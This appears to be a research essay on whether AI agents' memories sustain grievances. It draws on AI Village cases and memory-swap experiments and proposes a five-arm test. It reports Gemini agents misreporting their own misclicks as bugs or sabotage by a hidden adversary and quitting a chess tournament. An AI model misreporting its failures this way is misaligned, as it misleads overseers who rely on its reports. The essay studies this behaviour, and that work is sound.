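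The test is harsh because the model must continue from the middle of a reply, where a sudden change of tone would read oddly. An agent that reads its notes at the start of a session begins a new reply, so it can change tone more easily. Dhoot and colleagues tested something closer to this by editing the first six replies in a conversation to sound more frustrated, then scoring the replies that followed. Gemma 3's replies stayed at the same level of frustration. Scores for the newer Gemma 4 dropped sharply, though on maths puzzles they remained somewhat above normal but below 5.

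This test is a useful reverse of the placeholder test because it adds frustration instead of removing it. Two generations of the same model family reacted very differently, which suggests that a model's sensitivity to its own past mood depends on its training. Gemma 3 would probably have been very frustrated by the seventh turn anyway, so its result is less informative than it looks. Gemma 4 may also have noticed that someone had tampered with its replies, which Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge models can sometimes do. Their informal post gives few figures.

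After ordinary rejections, Gemma 4's frustration still climbed from turn to turn, slightly more than in other models but far less than in Gemma 3. Its reasoning, scored separately, stayed calm and analytical while its replies became more emotional. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning and replies became more emotional together. The uncertainty is large, but the Gemma 4 result suggests that Gemini's visible thoughts in the AI Village could have been breezier than its chat messages even without a second model rewriting them.

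### From chats to agents

The two controls cover one model and conversations of a few turns, with a user who rejects everything. *Gemma Gets Help*, a follow-up that retrains Gemma 3 to be less frustrated, points out that agent scaffolds routinely feed models rejections, so this user is less artificial than he seems. An ordinary agent with failing tools therefore belongs in the top left corner of the table, since it receives bad news and can see its own earlier words.

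No study appears to have repeated the placeholder test on an agent and scored its mood. Studies of performance suggest that hiding all of a model's earlier replies would help on some tasks and hurt on others. In Li and colleagues' full experiment on 2,973 conversations with five models, replacing earlier replies improved the average score by only 0.027. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required the right function calls and fell by 0.133 on coding. One model, DeepSeek V3.2, did worse overall. On tasks with a clear right answer, the change made 51% of the failed conversations succeed but 15% of the successful ones fail. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) similarly reports that models often do about as well without their earlier replies, and that removing them partly restores performance in long maths conversations.

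Li and colleagues then took 237 conversations that had gone badly and replaced one reply at a time. Of these conversations, 63.7% had at least one reply whose removal improved the result, but most replies made no difference. The replies that did were not especially likely to be recent. Researchers could use the same method on a distressed agent, removing one complaint at a time to see whether a single early entry set off the rest.

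Hiding an agent's failures also has a drawback that could not be seen in the puzzles, because Gemma's wrong answers had no lasting effects. An agent's mistakes can leave a wrong setting or a missing file. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused agents partway through tasks such as filling in a weekly plan, just after an agent had made a wrong entry. They edited the record of what had happened, left the plan unchanged, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They measured how many of the next few entries (usually three) were correct at the end.

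When the record falsely showed that the agent had entered the correct value, the share fell from 50% to 44%. When a truthful note pointed out the error and gave the correct value, the share was 66%, compared with 51% for an empty note of the same length. The correct value was visible in both edited records, so a model that only copied it should have benefited from either. A scaffold that deleted an agent's failures to improve the agent's mood could have the same problem, because the agent would encounter the old errors again without knowing where they came from.

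For stored notes, the closest control is Dabas and colleagues' comparison of biased and neutral memories, which separates the effect of what the notes contain from the effect of having a memory at all. They also varied the share of biased memories and found that a small fraction could produce almost the full effect. If grievances work the same way, an agent could delete most of its complaints and still be nearly as affected by the ones it kept.

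## What happens when an agent's notes are corrected or swapped

If stored notes sustain an agent's grievance, changing the notes should change what the agent writes in later sessions. Nobody seems to have tested this cleanly on a distressed agent. But the AI Village staff have corrected Gemini 2.5 Pro's beliefs about its computer several times, and some of those corrections went into its memory. Researchers have also swapped agents' memories in a simulated social world, but those agents had little cause for grievance.

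### One message, two memories

The staff's earlier attempts to stop the bug reports, in September and October 2025, had little effect. In its summary of the October week, AI Digest still described the agents as constantly battling supposed bugs.

In early December, the two Geminis were compiling catalogues of faults, with entries such as "The Toast Blockade" and "Search Bar Resistance". *Each agent* (2025), AI Digest's recap of that week, dates Binksmith's next correction to 9 December, day 252. He told the agents that unexpected behaviour nearly always came from a wrong input. This time he also named both Geminis as "particularly prone to misinterpreting their mistakes in this way". One of them replied that its whole catalogue rested on misinterpretations and that adding to it would be a waste of time.

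Kozobarich and Horwitz quote almost the same words from Binksmith in their story about Gemini 3 Pro, so one message probably led to two very different memory entries. Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded a "Day 252 Operational Reset" in which its whole view of the world had collapsed. Gemini 3 Pro recorded that it had debunked the bugs itself and did not mention Binksmith.

Accounts differ on how Gemini 3 Pro responded to the news. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that it wanted a human volunteer to check. AI Digest's *Gemini 3 Pro*, which includes a history by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that may contain errors, says the agent immediately retracted everything and apologized to the team. Both could be true if it apologized in chat and asked for the volunteer afterwards. It also wrote a "User Guide to a Stable Reality" for the other agents. One of the guide's laws was "The environment is stable. We are clumsy." So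 it publicly admitted some of the blame but didn't record that in its memory.

Gemini 2.5 Pro spent much of the rest of that week trying to receive one file. An emailed copy never arrived, a shared link refused the connection, and one of the download programs it tried was not installed. After two and a half days, Gemini 3 Pro pasted the file into the chat in 24 pieces. The recap includes no new theory of failure from this period, which is weak evidence that the correction helped. But the following week, ten days after the reset, Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed the chess site for its misclicks and withdrew from the tournament.

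Gemini 3 Pro's correction seems to have lasted longer. During the chess week it correctly attributed a failure to operator error, although it blamed its human helper. A copy of its memory from 6 March 2026, three days before it left the Village, has the motto "Stability is the ultimate feature" near the top. The visible part still sounds military, with a "risk assessment" of another agent, but it contains no complaint about the computer.

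A flattering false note may work better than a painful accurate one, and Claudius's identity crisis in Project Vend also ended with a false note. But Gemini 3 Pro was also the more capable model, so it may have had fewer failures to explain. It had joined the Village only on 19 November, so Binksmith's message followed three weeks of its complaints, compared with more than seven months of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. With only two agents, we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

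### Nine minutes in June

On 22 June 2026 the staff gave every other agent the goal of helping Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked the helpers to remain "true to what you think is logical and real", a sensible precaution because the Claudes had adopted Gemini's beliefs about bugs before. About fifteen agents took part and could operate Gemini's computer remotely.

The two accounts of the day probably agree on how long the recovery took. AI Village puts it at nine minutes. In AI Digest's recap, the staff's message appears at 16:00 and the network tests that changed Gemini's mind appear under 17:04, over an hour later. But the agents probably did not start work until about 17:00, since the Village was running for four hours a day that week and the first agent message quoted from the next day is timed at 17:01. If so, the staff counted the nine minutes from when the agents started.

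In those minutes the other agents persuaded Gemini to run some simple tests instead of dismantling its firewall, and it gave up its belief in an adversary. Claude Opus 4.8 then warned it against repeating that reasoning. Opus also adapted Gemini's mantra, "The watch is unbroken", and told it that the watch had never been under siege. Gemini said that the watch had been "handed to the group". The staff found the full correction in Gemini's memory that evening and again a week later.

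The correction was tested almost immediately. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) reports that Gemini's computer froze on 24 June and that Gemini spent nearly the whole day posting identical SOS messages about a text-encoding error. GPT-5.2 passed the messages on, and a staff member eventually came to help. A week earlier, Gemini would probably have taken a frozen computer as proof of sabotage. This time it reported a technical fault, which fits the staff's summary of the following week, "everything is now a bug". It still repeated itself as much as before.

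This suggests that notes matter more for a specific theory, such as the hidden adversary, than for the general habit of blaming the computer. The theory had not returned a week after the correction, but the habit has come back after every correction since September 2025. The habit probably has another source, either Gemini's training or the misclicks themselves, which continue regardless of what Gemini's memory contains.

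Claude Sonnet 5.5 disagreed with the staff's report, writing in the November 2026 history on AI Digest's page about Gemini that the retraction "didn't hold for long". The staff published their account on 3 July, according to AI Village's archive, and had checked the memory about a week after the intervention. Gemini could have relapsed at any time after that check. Sonnet may also have counted the new bug reports as a relapse. AI Digest warns that the AIs writing its summaries can't see inside the agents' computer sessions, so the remark is weak evidence until someone finds the adversary in Gemini's memory again.

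### Why the corrections do not isolate the notes

No one changed only the notes in any of these cases. Gemini read Binksmith's message in chat in December. In June it had the attention of fifteen agents, fresh test results and help with its computer. It had already changed its mind when it wrote the correction down, so the entry may have helped it keep the new belief or may only have recorded it. There was also no uncorrected copy for comparison.

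Each correction also left Gemini's old complaints in its blog posts and chat history, where it could read them again. By June 2026 these complaints included the Manifesto.

Gemini's work also changed at about the same time. The day after the June intervention, the staff asked the agents to play games. On 6 July they gave each of 22 agents its own goal, as AI Digest reports. Gemini's was to write a web serial. Claude Opus 4.8's was to help all the others reach their goals, and this included publishing Gemini's chapters. Gemini may therefore have been calmer in the autumn as much because of the new work as because of an entry in its memory.

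The staff step in when Gemini is at its worst, so some of the apparent benefit of any intervention would have happened anyway. Suppose Gemini's frustration varies randomly from week to week around an average of 4 out of 10, and the staff intervene whenever it reaches 8. The following week will usually be closer to 4 even if they do nothing. A fair comparison would need equally bad weeks in which nobody helped.

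### Swapping memories in a simulated world

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by copying an agent and changing the copy's memory. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) did this with agents in a closed social world in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. Each of the 50 agents had a persona, a fixed description of an invented person that stayed in its prompt, and a memory that it wrote itself. The agents had no tasks. They could post on a public feed, send private messages, join group workspaces or do nothing. All of them ran on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model from Alibaba.

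The software saved a complete copy of every agent at set times. The researchers tested these copies outside the running world, so the tests could not affect it. They could also return to the same saved moment as often as they liked, which is impossible in the Village.

For the transplant, the researchers created a separate world with a 51st agent, whose persona was strongly authoritarian. Using saved copies, they then swapped this agent's memory with an ordinary agent's and left both personas unchanged. They skipped the first checkpoint, when the memories were still empty and a swap could have no effect.

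Each copy then worked through 40 tasks, from which the researchers calculated 105 measures of personality. Their index is a copy's distance from the average ordinary agent across all 105 measures. A score of 0 means no distance at all, and 1 is the most extreme result the unaltered authoritarian agent ever produced. They began with a single pair of agents and later extended the test to twenty pairs:

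| Persona | Memory | First pair | Twenty pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | – | 0.19 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | – | 0.90 |

(The first and last rows are the unaltered agents that the twenty pairs are compared with.)

Giving ordinary agents the authoritarian memory moved their scores about 59% of the way from 0.19 to 0.90. Giving the authoritarian agent an ordinary memory moved its score about 47% of the way back. An agent's written memory therefore mattered roughly as much as its persona description. Memory mattered slightly more, since the copy with the authoritarian memory scored higher than the copy with the authoritarian persona in 15 of the 20 pairs, by 0.037 on average (p = 0.02).

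The index measures distance but not direction, so an agent that had merely become strange could also score 0.6. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because the swapped copies lie between the ordinary agents and the authoritarian one on a plot of the two main dimensions of personality.

This is good evidence that an agent's behaviour can depend on its notes, which is the hardest to establish of the three things that a claim of amplification requires. It is not evidence about distress, because the index is built from personality tests and does not measure frustration or grievance as such. It is also not evidence of growth, because the researchers did not follow the swapped copies from session to session to see whether they became more authoritarian than the donor.

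The results may not apply to other agents. All twenty pairs used the same donor, world and model, and the donor was an extreme case, about 14 standard deviations outside the ordinary population. The experiment also couldn't compare the effect of notes with the effect of training, because every agent had the same weights and the personas were only text in a prompt. The authoritarian agent had written its own memory, so its persona had already shaped what it recorded and how. Gemini's notes would likewise carry some of Gemini's temperament to any agent that received them.

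### Swapping agents in a running world

Alisch and colleagues also restarted the world with some agents' records swapped and ran it for another day. This time they moved the conversation history along with the memory, so the results apply to the two together. The authoritarian agent had fallen silent by the end of the original run. An ordinary agent that received its records took no action for 24 hours, while an unaltered copy of the same agent took 49 actions in that time. All 45 passages of the altered agent's reasoning were closer in wording to the authoritarian agent's than to its own. The authoritarian agent, given the ordinary agent's records, became slightly active and took four actions.

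An agent can apparently inherit inactivity from another agent's records. That matters for cases such as Gemini's waiting loops, where the main symptom was also inactivity. But the evidence comes from a single pair of agents, restarted late in a run when one of them had nothing left to do.

Another swap involved two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn. In an unaltered continuation, Leonard's regular correspondent, Mary, sent 574 messages to Leonard's account. After the swap, she sent none to that account and began writing to Jacquelynn's, which now had Leonard's memory. Changing an agent's notes can therefore change how other agents treat it. In a long experiment among other agents, it would be hard to separate the direct effect of a note from the effect of this change in treatment.

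The researchers also scored the agents' text for eleven expressed emotions, including anger, sadness and desperation, by passing it through a second, smaller model and measuring that model's internal activity. When agents received another agent's memory and history, their emotional profile moved 86% of the way towards the donor's. Of all the results in this research, this comes closest to showing that a mood can move with an agent's records, but it rests on at most four agents, none of which was struggling with a broken tool.

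The researchers also found little sign of moods building up. After they accounted for each agent's usual tendencies, the emotions and traits in its reasoning still predicted what it would do a few hours later, but the strength of this prediction halved every 60 to 90 minutes. A mood that faded at that rate would be gone by the next day unless something renewed it, such as another failure or a note.

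### A five-arm test

The missing experiment would apply Alisch and colleagues' method to the Village's distressed agent. Researchers would save the agent at many points in its run and, from each point, start five copies with the same tasks on identical computers. One copy would keep its notes, one would have them wiped, one would get a neutral rewrite with the same facts, and one would get a calm agent's notes about similar work. The fifth would keep the original notes but run on a different, calmer model.

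Each copy would run for several sessions. In some sessions a tool would break at a fixed moment, and in the others everything would work. Scorers who did not know which copy they were reading would rate its frustration from 0 to 10. They would also record actions, such as whether it quit, appealed to outsiders or checked that a supposed fault was real.

| Copy | If the notes drive it | If training does | If the surroundings do | If the logs overstate it |
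|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes intact | Frustration returns even in quiet sessions, and grows | Strong reaction to each fault, but no growth | Frustration rises and falls with the faults | No steady growth under blind scoring |
| Notes wiped | Calm at first, then builds up again | Same as intact | Same as intact | Tone may change, actions do not |
| Notes rewritten neutrally | Calmer if the wording matters, unchanged if the facts do | Same as intact | Same as intact | Tone may change, actions do not |
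| Calm agent's notes | Calm, like the donor | Same as intact | Same as intact | Tone may change, actions do not |
| Different model, notes intact | New model takes up the grievance | Calm | Same as intact | Tone may change, actions do not |

Wiping the notes would test the first explanation against the others, but it could not distinguish training from surroundings, because both predict the same result. Swapping in a different model is meant to separate those two. A second copy of that model would need to run with wiped notes, to show whether the first had picked up anything from the notes it inherited. The original Gemma and the version that Soligo and colleagues retrained would make a good pair if they can handle the tasks, since they differ in temperament and little else.

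The results would probably not match any single column. In the Gemma conversations, rejection and the model's own earlier words multiplied each other's effects. If notes work the same way, the wiped copy would be calmer than the intact one mainly in sessions with a fault.

An agent whose notes are wiped will also have new failures if it loses its passwords and its shop's address, and these could make it more frustrated for reasons unrelated to its old complaints. The wiped copy should therefore keep a bare list of such details, padded with neutral text to the length of the original notes. All the copies would also have to lose access to old blog posts and chat searches, or the wiped one could look up its grievance again.

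### How many runs it would take

The number of saved points needed, $n$, depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect and how much the copies vary by chance:

$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the smallest difference in frustration worth detecting, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between two copies from the same saved point. The value of $z_\alpha$ depends on how often the researchers will accept a false alarm, and $z_\beta$ on how often they want to detect a real difference.

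Suppose they want to detect a difference of 1.5 points, somewhat less than the 2.1 points that hiding Gemma's replies removed, and that $s$ is 2. For an 80% chance of detection, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. They would compare four altered copies with the intact one, so to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% they would allow each comparison 1.25%, which makes $z_\alpha$ 2.50. Then

$$n = \frac{(2.50 + 0.84)^2 \times 2^2}{1.5^2} \approx 20$$

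A standard correction for small samples raises this to 23. If all the checkpoints come from one agent, they resemble one another, so each adds less information than an independent one would. In Alisch and colleagues' first pair, ten checkpoints provided about as much information as 6.7 independent ones. At that rate, matching 23 independent checkpoints takes 35 from one agent, or 175 runs with five copies of each.

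If every run lasts five sessions of 40 actions, the total is 35,000 actions, about a tenth of what Gemini 2.5 Pro had performed in the Village by November 2026. Adding the companion copy for the different model would raise that total by a fifth. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more runs, because halving $\delta$ roughly quadruples the number needed. Results from 35 saved points of one agent would still apply only to that agent, so it would be better to spread the same number of runs across several agents, using a few saved points from each.

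The model must also stay the same throughout. Alisch and colleagues used open-weight models for their repeated worlds partly because companies update hosted models without notice. With a hosted model such as Gemini, researchers would have to run all five copies at the same time, so that any update affected them equally.

### What the Village's records could supply

AI Digest has already collected much of the raw material. Its dataset covers the Village since 2 April 2025 and includes about 165,000 memory entries, 123,000 chat messages, 1.14 million steps of computer use, and screenshots. Researchers have to apply for access, and AI Digest reviews each request.

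These records could serve as the first arm, the agent with its notes intact, if scorers rated Gemini's sessions blind. The screenshots would help scorers tell real faults from misclicks. AI Digest advises checking the screenshots because agents often misreport what happened.

Searching the memory entries could also show whether the day 252 correction was still in Gemini's memory when it quit the chess tournament, and whether the adversary returned after June. If Gemini blamed the site while that correction was in its memory, then notes affect its behaviour less than the June episode suggests.

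Nobody seems to have wiped a Village agent's memory, but the agents rewrite their own when it gets too long, and some complaints presumably disappear each time. Comparing sessions after a rewrite that dropped complaints with sessions after one that kept them would be a rough substitute for a wipe. But the agent decides what to drop, and it may drop a complaint because the problem no longer bothers it.

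Changes the staff made to the memory system would be more useful, since an agent's mood is unlikely to have caused them. The dataset includes a dated list of scaffold changes, including changes to memory. Researchers could compare Gemini's frustration before and after each memory change, and use the Claudes' scores over the same dates to control for anything else that changed in the Village.

The other three arms need new runs. The dataset could supply real notes and tasks for them, but it omits the agents' exact prompts, and the scaffold's code is not public. AI Digest says it may release the prompts to vetted researchers. For now, outsiders can only approximate a Village agent, while AI Digest has everything it needs to restart one with different notes.
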